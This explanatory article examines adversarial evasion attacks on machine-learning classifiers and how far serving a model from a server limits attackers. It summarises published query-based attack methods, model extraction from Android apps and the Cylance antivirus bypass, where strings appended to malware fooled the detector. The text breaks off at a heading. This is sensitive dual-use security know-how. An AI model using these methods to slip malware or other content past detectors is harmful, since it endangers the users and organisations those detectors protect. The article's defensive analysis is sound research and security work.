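# Remote hosting as a defence: how serving a model from the cloud limits what attackers know, and how far that protects it

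## Evasion attacks and what the attacker needs to know

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into many kinds of object. Training on examples sets its parameters, a long list of numbers that determine its answer to any input. An owner can ship those parameters to users, for instance inside a phone app. With remote hosting, the owner keeps them on a server, and users send inputs and receive answers through an API (application programming interface).

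In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, without altering the model's training data or parameters. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change can be very slight. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a panda photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

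Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. Those filters gave every word a weight and added the weights up, so a spammer who knew the weights could get past the filter with the fewest changes by starting with the words that had the largest weights. Remote hosting hides the weights, so how well it protects a model depends largely on how much harder evasion is without them.

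### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input as a list of numbers (its features, such as pixel values), C(x) for the class the model assigns to it, and δ for the change the attacker makes. The attacker wants to

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x).

The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is commonly measured as the largest change to any single feature (the max norm) or as ordinary straight-line distance. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker is allowed. For images, ε is usually set small enough that a person would not notice the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class t looks for a δ that gives C(x + δ) = t instead.

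This formulation doesn't show the attacker which changes to try, because the predicted class either flips or it doesn't. Biggio and Roli therefore have the attacker maximise a quantity that changes smoothly, the model's score for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its score for the right one. The attack succeeds once this difference is above zero. The attacker can find out how to raise it from the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each feature, that measures how the model's output changes when that feature changes.

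Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error that training tries to reduce, y is the correct label, θ is the parameters, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. The attack moves every feature up or down by the full budget, whichever increases the error. This takes little computation for anyone who has the model, but it requires θ, which an outsider who sends inputs to a server does not have.

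### A classifier with three features

A model small enough to work by hand shows what the gradient is worth. It computes

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1,

and answers "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" when f is below. The input x = (1, 1, 1) scores 0.5 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, so the answer is "positive". The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.15.

For a model like this, the gradient of f is w at every input. To lower the score, the attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the first and third features go down and the second goes up. The new input is (0.85, 1.15, 0.85), which scores 0.425 − 1.15 + 1.7 − 1 = −0.025, so the class flips.

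Each feature lowers the score by 0.15 times the absolute value of its weight. These absolute values add up to 3.5, so the score falls by 0.525, just over the 0.5 needed. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for linear classifiers, moving every feature by twice the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values reverses the score's sign but keeps its size. In the toy model that step is about 0.286, twice the smallest budget, and takes f from 0.5 to −0.5.

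An attacker who doesn't know w still knows that it is worth changing every feature by the full 0.15, but not in which direction to change each one. There are eight possible combinations of directions.

| Change to x₁, x₂, x₃ (each by 0.15) | f | Class |
|---|---|---|
| down, up, down | −0.025 | negative |
| up, up, down | 0.125 | positive |
| down, down, down | 0.275 | positive |
| up, down, down | 0.425 | positive |
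| down, up, up | 0.575 | positive |
| up, up, up | 0.725 | positive |
| down, down, up | 0.875 | positive |
| up, down, up | 1.025 | positive |

A blind guess succeeds one time in eight, and half of the guesses raise the model's confidence in the right answer. The attack depends only on the signs of the three weights, not their exact values, so the attacker was missing just three yes-or-no facts.

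### Why blind guessing gets worse as inputs grow

If only one sign pattern works, a random guess has a one in 2ⁿ chance of success for n features, or about one in a thousand at ten features and one in a million at twenty. This somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty, because it assumes a budget that is only just large enough. In the toy model, a second pattern also works when the budget is a little above 0.2.

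A better comparison is between how far an informed step and a random one move the score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an informed step moves it by εmn, where ε is the change to each feature, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. Every change moves the score in the same direction, so the effect grows in proportion to n while each change stays tiny. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and if the weights are of similar size, the typical effect is about εm√n, which is smaller than the informed attacker's by a factor of √n. Even if the blind attacker changes each feature by twice as much as an informed attacker needs to, a standard bound on sums of random signs (Hoeffding's inequality) caps the chance of success at e^(−n/8). For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, with 784 features, that is less than one in 10⁴².

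Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Gradient-sign changes of 0.25, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. Training with random noise did little to protect against this kind of attack. When they trained a neural network on digits with random noise of the same size added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples in one version of the test and 90.4% in another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on gradient-sign examples reduced this to 17.9%.

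The same gap appears in how large a random change has to be to fool the model. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier whose smallest successful perturbation stays at 0.1 however many features there are. With 2,500 features, random noise has to be at least 15 times larger. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for linear classifiers and others whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as large as the smallest change that works, where d is the number of features. For the photographs in their experiments, √d is about 400, and noise that strong is easy to see.

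The second half of their result covers an attacker who can find the best change within a random slice of the possible directions, m dimensions out of d. The factor then drops to √(d/m). With one per cent of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest one that works, which may still escape notice in a complex image. On VGG-19, a large image network, the average measured factor was within about 4% of the predicted one. So the protection weakens quickly once an attacker has even partial information about the gradient.

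Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found it false, because the networks were more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The linear toy model is therefore a poor theory of why deep networks fail, but an informed step still has an advantage over a blind one in deep networks, as Fawzi and colleagues measured.

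### Three levels of knowledge

Real attackers usually know something about the model they are attacking, but not everything. Researchers classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli were using all three terms by 2017. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues drew on such earlier work in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) to set out a standard terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

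A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system: the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the settings used in training and, for evasion, the parameters. The attacker may also know which defences the owner has put in place. In the toy model, this attacker knows w and b. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but they make it to test a system against the worst case.

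A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may still have query access, which lets them send inputs and see predictions as any customer of a cloud service can. In the toy model, they send (1, 1, 1) and get back "positive" or the score 0.5, depending on what the owner chose to return. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

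Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data of the same kind as the training set. For the toy model, the attacker could know that it is linear in three features without knowing the weights.

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters. They argue that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker has a rough idea of some of these. Someone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. In other fields, the attacker must first find out what sort of features the model uses. For example, adding code that never runs will have no effect on a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. In the toy model, the attacker needed only the signs of the weights, and a spammer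 can guess these for many words by reading spam.

The huge odds against blind guessing apply to attackers who can make only small changes to an input, and many real attackers can make larger ones. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites built to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than gradients. A phishing page only has to keep fooling its victims, so attackers can make crude changes to it.

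### Existing and being found

Moving a model to a server does not change its adversarial examples. The point (0.85, 1.15, 0.85) scores −0.025 whether w is in a public file or on a locked machine. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* states mathematically that misclassified points exist at a very small distance from x, and this claim does not depend on what an attacker knows.

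Hiding w changes how many queries an attacker needs to find such a point. In the toy model, an attacker who knows w needs none, while one who sees only the returned class can try the eight patterns in random order, which takes four or five queries on average and never more than eight. In a large model, the same blind search is hopeless. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which made the problem famous for deep networks, describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an input. The paper reports finding them by optimisation, with access to the model's internals.

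A low evasion rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a secure model. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy the researchers could think of worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. The researchers suspected, but had not proved, that this was because the features lay behind a complicated non-linear transformation that an attacker could not easily invert. Biggio, Roli and colleagues then evaded non-linear classifiers of the same general type by using the gradient, which gives the direction of change without inverting the transformation. The PDF researchers later used that method on PDF detectors and found them vulnerable.

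When attacks on a hidden model fail, the failures show only how hard the model is to attack with the methods tried so far. Better methods can make it easier to attack even if the model doesn't change. An attacker can estimate the gradient from the server's answers, prepare the attack on a similar model, or, if the model is as simple as the toy model, work out w itself from a handful of scores.

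## Deciding where the model runs: what remote hosting hides

An owner who ships a model inside an app or device puts the weights file on hardware the user controls. The owner can add some protection with obfuscation, which scrambles the file so that it is hard to read, or with a secure enclave, a part of the processor that shields code and memory from the rest of the device. The alternative is to host the model remotely.

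The table compares what an attacker gets from each deployment. The attacker here is an ordinary customer who has a device or an account and has not broken into the server.

| | Shipped in an app or device | Shipped with obfuscation or an enclave | Kept on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, from the app's files or the device's memory | Sometimes, with more work | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Often, at least in part | Only what the owner publishes or the attacker can infer |
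| Input size | Yes | Usually | Often, from documentation or upload limits |
| Pre-processing | Yes, from the app's code | Usually, unless it also runs in the enclave | Only the steps that run on the user's side |
| Training data | No, unless the owner has described it | No, unless the owner has described it | No, unless the owner has described it |
| Scores | Yes | Usually | Only if the service returns them |
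| Labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited offline trials | Yes | Yes, unless the enclave limits them | No |

Being able to test a model offline can help an attacker as much as knowing its weights. Someone with a working copy of the three-feature toy model could try all eight patterns of changes without reading the weights and without the owner finding out. If the model runs on the owner's server instead, each trial is a query that the owner can log, charge for or refuse.

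### The NCSC's argument for limiting access

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assumes that attackers who know more about a model can build better attacks on it. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) place that knowledge on a scale from "transparent box" to "opaque box", which correspond to white-box and black-box attacks. A newer edition, *Machine learning principles*, calls these "open box" and "closed box".

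Remote hosting limits what outsiders know about a model, but how much depends on what else they can find out. The NCSC notes that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed system that people can reach only through a controlled interface.

The 2022 edition also warns that when a model runs in many places, an attacker who gets hold of one copy can use it to create an attack that works on all of them. The NCSC considers this especially important for mass-produced consumer products, because attackers can buy one and take it apart. If every phone ran the toy model, someone could discover on their own phone that the model misclassifies (0.85, 1.15, 0.85), and that input would produce the same error on every other phone.

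A hosted service usually gives all its customers the same model too, so an adversarial example found through one account will generally work through another. But with a hosted service, the attacker has to find that example by sending queries. The owner can also replace the model for everyone at once, without waiting for millions of devices to update.

### Models taken out of Android apps

Android apps are a good place to measure how easily shipped models leak, because anyone can download and unpack them. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. In 602 of these (41%), the model was unencrypted in the app package.

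Encryption protects a model in storage, but the phone has to decrypt it to run it. Sun and colleagues therefore ran apps that had encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted versions. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. They also traced 18 distinct extracted models to 347 apps, only 43% of the apps with protected models, so the 66% probably refers to the apps they ran. Some owners had encrypted their models several times or encrypted the code as well, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. They deliberately kept their tools simple and regard their results as a lower bound on the problem.

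Attackers can't always extract a model from an app. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), a watermarking scheme for app models, an earlier extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Developers can write their own decryption routines, which makes it hard to know in advance where to look for the decrypted model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of attacks and 44 of defences. One of the attack studies extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Unpacking the app had a success rate of 48.81%, while more advanced methods, which read memory or measured side effects such as timing, often failed on real apps.

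These averages are little comfort to an owner whose model appears in many apps, as the 18 models did in Sun and colleagues' study. An attacker who wants that model can look for the app that protects it worst.

Attackers who have the model file still need to convert it into a form they can attack. Many app models use TensorFlow Lite, a framework for phones that computes a model's answers but not its gradients. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 real app models into a form that does provide gradients. White-box attacks that repeated small gradient steps then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

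This gap probably overstates the protection that hosting would have given, because the black-box figure depends on which attack the researchers used. In another study in the same review, the attackers collected a model's answers and trained a substitute model on them, and their attacks on ten real apps succeeded 66.60% of the time on average. The two studies used different apps, so their figures are not directly comparable, but attackers without the weights can clearly succeed more than 10% of the time.

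Some attacks use the extracted file only to find a similar public model. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched TensorFlow Hub, a public library of models, for close relatives of the models in ten Android apps, and used them to attack all ten apps successfully. They also found that many of the models in hundreds of apps were similar to each other, because developers often start from a public model and train it further for their own task (fine-tuning). *Smart App Attack* (2022) describes a grey-box method that identifies the public parent and how the developer adapted it, then trains a new model for crafting the adversarial images. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report a success rate above 70% for it on real apps. In both cases the attackers began by examining the shipped model, which a hosted service would not have given them.

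### The Cylance bypass

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get almost any malware past an antivirus product from Cylance. The product used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and benign, and the network ran on customers' own computers.

They first switched on detailed logging, which showed the score the product gave each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.

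Cylance's model was stored encrypted in one of the product's files. The key was easy to find in the code, but at first the researchers didn't need it. They wrote a small program that loaded the encrypted model into the product's scoring code, so they could score any file on their own machine.

The researchers then read the code and learned what to change. The product turned each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the pieces of text (strings) in the file. Text is easy to add to a program without affecting how it runs. The researchers also found a list of a few dozen families of programs that Cylance had made exceptions for, including an online game. They suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main model to treat this game as harmless, which would have biased the model towards the game's text.

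They bought the game, copied about 5 MB of strings from its main program and added them to the end of the Mimikatz file, which raised the score from −852 to 999. Before choosing the game, they had decrypted the model's data and retrieved its list of hashed strings. They compared the game's strings with that list and kept only those that Cylance's model used, which cut the addition to 60 KB.

Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, lists a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Attackers needed little effort or skill, because they only had to append text to a file.

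Skylight's researchers did not use gradients and said they were not AI experts, but the shipped product gave them the scoring code, the list of exceptions and as many private trials as they wanted. If the detector had run on a server, they might still have guessed that adding text from harmless programs would help, much as spammers learned to choose their words. But they would not have had the list that led them to this game, and they would have had to test every guess where the vendor could see it. If the server had returned scores, they could still have measured their progress.

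Cylance issued a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after it learned of the flaw, and products connected to its services received it automatically. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. With a hosted detector, Cylance could have changed the model for all customers at once, but that would not have solved the problem. The CERT Coordination Center thought the features left in the model after the patch would almost certainly give attackers enough room to tamper with it, and did not expect an easy solution.

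### Protecting a model on the device

Some owners have to ship their models but want to keep some of the secrecy of a server. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, built a tool for this that rewrites a TensorFlow Lite model in five ways:

- **Renaming:** each layer gets a random name in place of one that describes what it does, such as "Conv2D".
- **Parameter encapsulation:** the tool conceals the weights, which an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file stores openly.
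- **Neural structure obfuscation:** it disguises how the layers fit together.
- **Shortcut injection:** it adds random connections between layers.
- **Extra layer injection:** it adds random layers.

The tool then builds a matching version of the TensorFlow Lite software, which runs the scrambled model and computes the same answers as the original. In tests on ten models, Zhou and colleagues found that this took up 20% more storage and had a negligible effect on speed. They report that it defeated the leading tools for reading and attacking app models.

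This takes very few resources, but it protects the model less than a server would, because the phone must still run the model and the attacker controls the phone. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind Your Boundaries* that defences of this kind offer no protection once the model is in the memory of a compromised device, because attackers can copy the memory or watch the program as it runs. Hiding the names of a network's operations may not hide its architecture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that timed the operations on a phone's graphics processor and identified the architecture with 97.2% accuracy even though the names were obfuscated.

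An attacker may only need to run the model, without reading it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app needed to run its model and writes scripts to operate them. It reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, despite encryption and code obfuscation. Skylight did much the same by hand when it ran Cylance's encrypted model. Running a model offline gives an attacker unlimited trials, which are enough for any black-box attack.

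An enclave protects the model better than obfuscation does because it keeps the weights out of the memory that the rest of the device can read. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that this kind of isolation makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have found ways around it, for example by measuring timing or other physical effects. Attackers can also send the model as many inputs as they like unless the enclave's software sets a limit. Very small devices may not be able to run strong protection at all. According to a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, cited in the same review, obfuscation and even standard encryption of network traffic are too demanding for them.

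Most of these defences aim to stop competitors from stealing a model, which is a different problem from evasion. About half of the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed dealt with theft. They matched none of the defence papers to adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack papers covered such attacks.

Another approach is to assume that attackers will capture a copy of the model and try to make that copy less useful against other devices. Zhang and colleagues do this by giving each device a slightly different model. They treat each row of weights in a layer as an arrow with a length and a direction, add random noise to the largest components of the direction, and then restore the original length. This is meant to change the shape of the boundary between classes, where adversarial examples lie, while leaving the answers to normal inputs mostly the same. The method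 needs no retraining.

Across four models and four types of attack, the method stopped an average of 68.68% of attacks made on one device from working on others, compared with 22.32% for the best competing defence. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by about one percentage point, to 97.54%. The protection rate fell to 59.63% when the researchers compressed the models, as developers often do for phones.

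Roughly three attacks in ten still carried over between devices. In the toy model, if two copies have weights of different sizes but the same signs, the best directions in which to change the input are the same for both, which may explain why small differences are not enough. The method also does not protect a captured device, because whoever holds it can attack it with full knowledge of its weights.

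### What a hosted service still gives away

An owner who keeps the weights on a server can still publish almost everything else about the model. The NCSC recommends that organisations review what they release about their systems, including marketing material, privacy policies, academic papers and open-source software. It adds that the details of many models in use may already be public, because much of the industry grew out of academic research, where people share their findings.

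Knowing which public model the owner started from can be especially useful to an attacker. The NCSC warns that an attacker with this knowledge can prepare an attack on their own model with the same parent, and that the similarities between the two models help the attack transfer. The newer edition extends the warning to services that run on a variant of an open-source large language model. Huang and colleagues had to search for public models related to the app models they studied. A company that names its base model in a blog post or job advert saves attackers that search.

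The input size is hard to hide because users need to know what they can send. The NCSC gives the example of a web page that resizes images to the model's input size before uploading them. Anyone who reads the page's code can learn the size and probably the resizing method. An error message that states the required dimensions also reveals the size. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on devices in which image dimensions were the most important information for copying the model successfully.

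Owners can reveal less by accepting inputs in a range of sizes and resizing them on the server. This also hides more of the pre-processing, which can spoil an attack prepared elsewhere. Owners can limit error messages to a statement that the service could not process the file, and keep the technical details in their own logs.

Response times are a subtler leak. Zhou and colleagues list delays among the signals attackers can use to estimate a network's architecture. The timing attacks that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review took place on the device itself, where an attacker can time separate operations or watch how programs use shared memory. Those results don't carry over directly to a remote service, because a customer sees only the total time for each answer, which also varies with network delays and other people's traffic. Large differences could still be informative. For example, if the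 service answers a repeated input much faster than a new one, it has probably stored its earlier answer.

### The price of hosting

A hosted model receives every input and returns every answer over a network. Sun and colleagues point out that the app therefore needs a constant connection, is unsuitable for real-time tasks such as live object detection, and requires users to upload their raw data. The owner also has to pay for computation that would otherwise happen on customers' phones.

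How much the delay matters depends on the task. A bank that checks a photographed document can usually wait a second for the answer. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers nearly three metres in a tenth of a second, and it must still recognise pedestrians when it has no signal. Tsiatsikas and colleagues mention pedestrian detection among the tasks that developers now run on the device. The owner of such a system has to ship the model on the device and should assume that attackers will obtain it.

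Privacy can rule out remote hosting even where the delay is acceptable. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that regulations in fields such as healthcare and finance typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. A hospital may therefore have to choose between keeping its patients' scans on its own machines and keeping a supplier's model secret from whoever uses those machines.

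Split computing is meant to avoid this choice. The device runs the first layers of the network and sends their output to the server, so the original image never leaves the device. But this output can still contain much of the image. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructed recognisable pictures from it after as many as 42 layers. Split computing also puts the weights of those first layers back on hardware that the attacker may control.

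## Estimating the cost of an attack by queries

An attacker without the gradient can estimate it from a hosted model's answers, or search by trial and error. Either way, the owner can convert the number of queries an attack needs into money and time. For example, a service might charge $1 per thousand queries and answer each one in a second.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the service returns scores. The attacker raises one feature by a small amount h and notes the score, then lowers it by h from its original value and notes the score again. The difference, divided by 2h, estimates that feature's entry in the gradient:

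ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This is the method of finite differences. In the toy model with h = 0.01, raising the first feature gives a score of 0.505 and lowering it gives 0.495. The difference is 0.01, and 0.01/0.02 is 0.5, which is the first weight. Six queries recover all three weights, and the attacker can then work out the successful change on paper.

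At two queries per feature, estimating a gradient takes six queries for an input with three features, but a photograph has many more. Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 features. One gradient therefore requires 536,406 queries, which would cost about $536 and take 6.2 days. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps, and a hundred would cost about $54,000 and take 1.7 years.

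*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made the method usable by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The name is short for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only a function's values. The attack picks 128 features at random, estimates the gradient for those, changes them immediately and moves on to another batch. It also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 3,072 values to find, and enlarges it to cover the image. For hard images, it refines the pattern in stages and concentrates on the regions where earlier changes were largest.

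They tried this on 150 photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which Inception-v3 was trained, and counted any wrong class as a success. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of them within 1,500 rounds. Each round takes 256 queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per photograph, fewer than it takes to estimate one full gradient. The changes to the photographs were about three times as large as those of a strong white-box attack, but still too small to see.

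Forcing one particular wrong answer took much longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which the first attack had failed and tried to make the network call it a grand piano, which it had given a probability of 0.0006%. They first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. On the illustrative service, that would cost $3,900 and take 45 days.

In these experiments, the researchers queried a model on their own machine, with h set to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.0001 would disappear on upload. An attacker querying a real service would need a larger step, and scores with enough decimal places to show its effect.

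### Changing every feature at once

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues cut the number of queries by changing all the features together in random directions. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for improving a quantity whose gradient is unknown.

Let F(x) be the score the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target class. NES replaces it with its average over a cloud of random points around x:

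F_σ(x) = E[F(x + σu)] = ∫ F(z) π(z) dz.

Here u is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, σ sets the width of the cloud, and π is the probability density of the points z = x + σu. Moving x moves the cloud but leaves the function F alone, so only π needs differentiating:

∇F_σ(x) = ∫ F(z) ∇π(z) dz = ∫ F(z) π(z) ∇log π(z) dz.

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. For a normal distribution, log π(z) is a constant minus ‖z − x‖²/2σ², and its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

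∇F_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u].

The right-hand side contains scores but no gradient of F, so the attacker can estimate it with queries. Ilyas and colleagues sample the directions in opposite pairs. With m pairs, which take 2m queries, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/m) Σ {[F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ} uᵢ.

Each term is a random direction multiplied by how steeply the score rises along it. Pairing the points removes the part of the score they share, which would otherwise add a lot of noise.

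Directions made only of +1s and −1s also work and keep the arithmetic simple. In the toy model, the score rises by 3.5 per unit along (1, −1, 1) and by 1.5 per unit along (1, 1, 1). Averaging 3.5·(1, −1, 1) and 1.5·(1, 1, 1) gives an estimate of (2.5, −1, 2.5). The true gradient is (0.5, −1, 2), so four queries were enough to get all three signs right, though two of the sizes are wrong and the choice of directions was lucky. Using all four pairs of opposite directions would recover the gradient exactly, but would take eight queries, compared with six for finite differences.

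Random directions take fewer queries than finite differences when there are many features and the attacker can make do with a poor estimate. For example, suppose a linear model has 268,203 weights of equal size, and the attacker's budget ε is ten times what someone with full knowledge would need. The attacker then needs only a tenth of the effect of a perfectly informed step, which means getting 55% of the signs right and 45% wrong. By a standard approximation, NES, which uses random directions, reaches 55% after about 8,500 queries. To get the same effect, finite differences would have to measure a tenth of the features and leave the rest unchanged, which would take about 53,600 queries.

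The saving depends on ε being well above what an informed attacker needs. If ε is only twice that, an attacker relying on queries must get 75% of the signs right, which takes about 244,000 queries with NES and 268,000 with finite differences. An owner who tests with a smaller ε should therefore expect the query count to rise steeply.

Ilyas and colleagues used the estimated gradient in an ordinary white-box attack. At each step, they moved every feature by a small amount in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient, then brought any feature that had changed by more than ε back within that limit. They tested this on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a random target class for each and ε = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs and took a median of 11,550 queries.

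An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. If the two versions are comparable, the gap between the median and the mean suggests that a minority of hard images used most of the queries. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the mean was 4,910.

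The 2017 version also describes an attack meant to produce images that still fool the network when rotated by up to 30 degrees. This took 3.78 million queries on average over ten images, even with ε doubled to 0.1. A printed picture shown to a camera needs this kind of tolerance, so the query counts for uploaded files may be far too low for physical attacks.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker needs to know only whether a change helped or hurt. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used random search, which makes a random change, keeps it if the score improves and discards it otherwise.

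In the toy model, suppose the attacker starts by raising all three features by 0.15, which gives a score of 0.725. Lowering the third feature instead brings the score down to 0.125, so the attacker keeps that change. Lowering the second as well raises the score to 0.425, so the attacker undoes it. Lowering the first instead gives −0.025, and the class flips on the fourth query.

Square Attack does the same with blocks of pixels. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value up or down by the full ε. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour inside it by +ε or −ε from the original image. It keeps the change if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The squares start at 5% of the image and get smaller as the attack goes on.

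The shape matters because most image networks begin with filters that process small square patches, and a square of changes covers as many whole patches as possible. On ResNet-50, another image network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the researchers scattered the changes over random pixels and chose each sign separately. An attacker who knows nothing about the model's weights can therefore avoid about four-fifths of the queries by using general knowledge of how image networks are built.

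Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and counted any wrong class as a success. It failed on 0.3% of images on Inception-v3 and 0.0% on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN. It averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 and 31 on VGG-16-BN. The median on VGG-16-BN was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the images.

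Random search also works on some models whose gradients mislead an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that earlier researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples, limiting changes to a straight-line distance of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 random starts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Making a model's gradient hard to use does not necessarily increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

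### When the service returns only a label

If the service returns only the class, the methods above have nothing to guide them. In the toy model, three of the four queries in the random search would have returned "positive", and the attacker could not have told which change had helped.

Ilyas and colleagues worked around this by building a substitute for the score. They start from a picture of the target class and gradually bring it closer to the original photograph. To estimate how stable the target label is, they add slight random noise to the current image 50 times and count how often the model still returns that label. NES can then use this count in place of a score.

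This attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images and took a median of 2.7 million queries per image. When the service returned the top class with its score, a similar attack took a median of 49,624 queries. The first attack took about 54 times as many queries, close to the 50 the attacker uses to replace each score.

#### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which is simpler and needs no substitute score. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different that input is from the original. Random noise usually works if any wrong class is acceptable, and a picture of the target class works if the attacker wants a particular one. The attack then moves towards the original in small steps while staying on the wrong side of the boundary between classes.

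At each step, the attack first moves in a random direction while staying the same distance from the original image, and checks whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the attack moves slightly closer to the original and checks again. It keeps only the moves that leave the label wrong.

Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the side where the model misclassifies the input. If far fewer do, the moves are too large for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. The attack finishes when it can no longer get closer to the original input.

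With enough queries, the Boundary Attack's final changes are about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per feature was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both white-box. Withholding scores therefore slows the attack but doesn't force a more visible change. The Boundary Attack wastes many queries, however, because rejected moves provide little information.

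#### HopSkipJump

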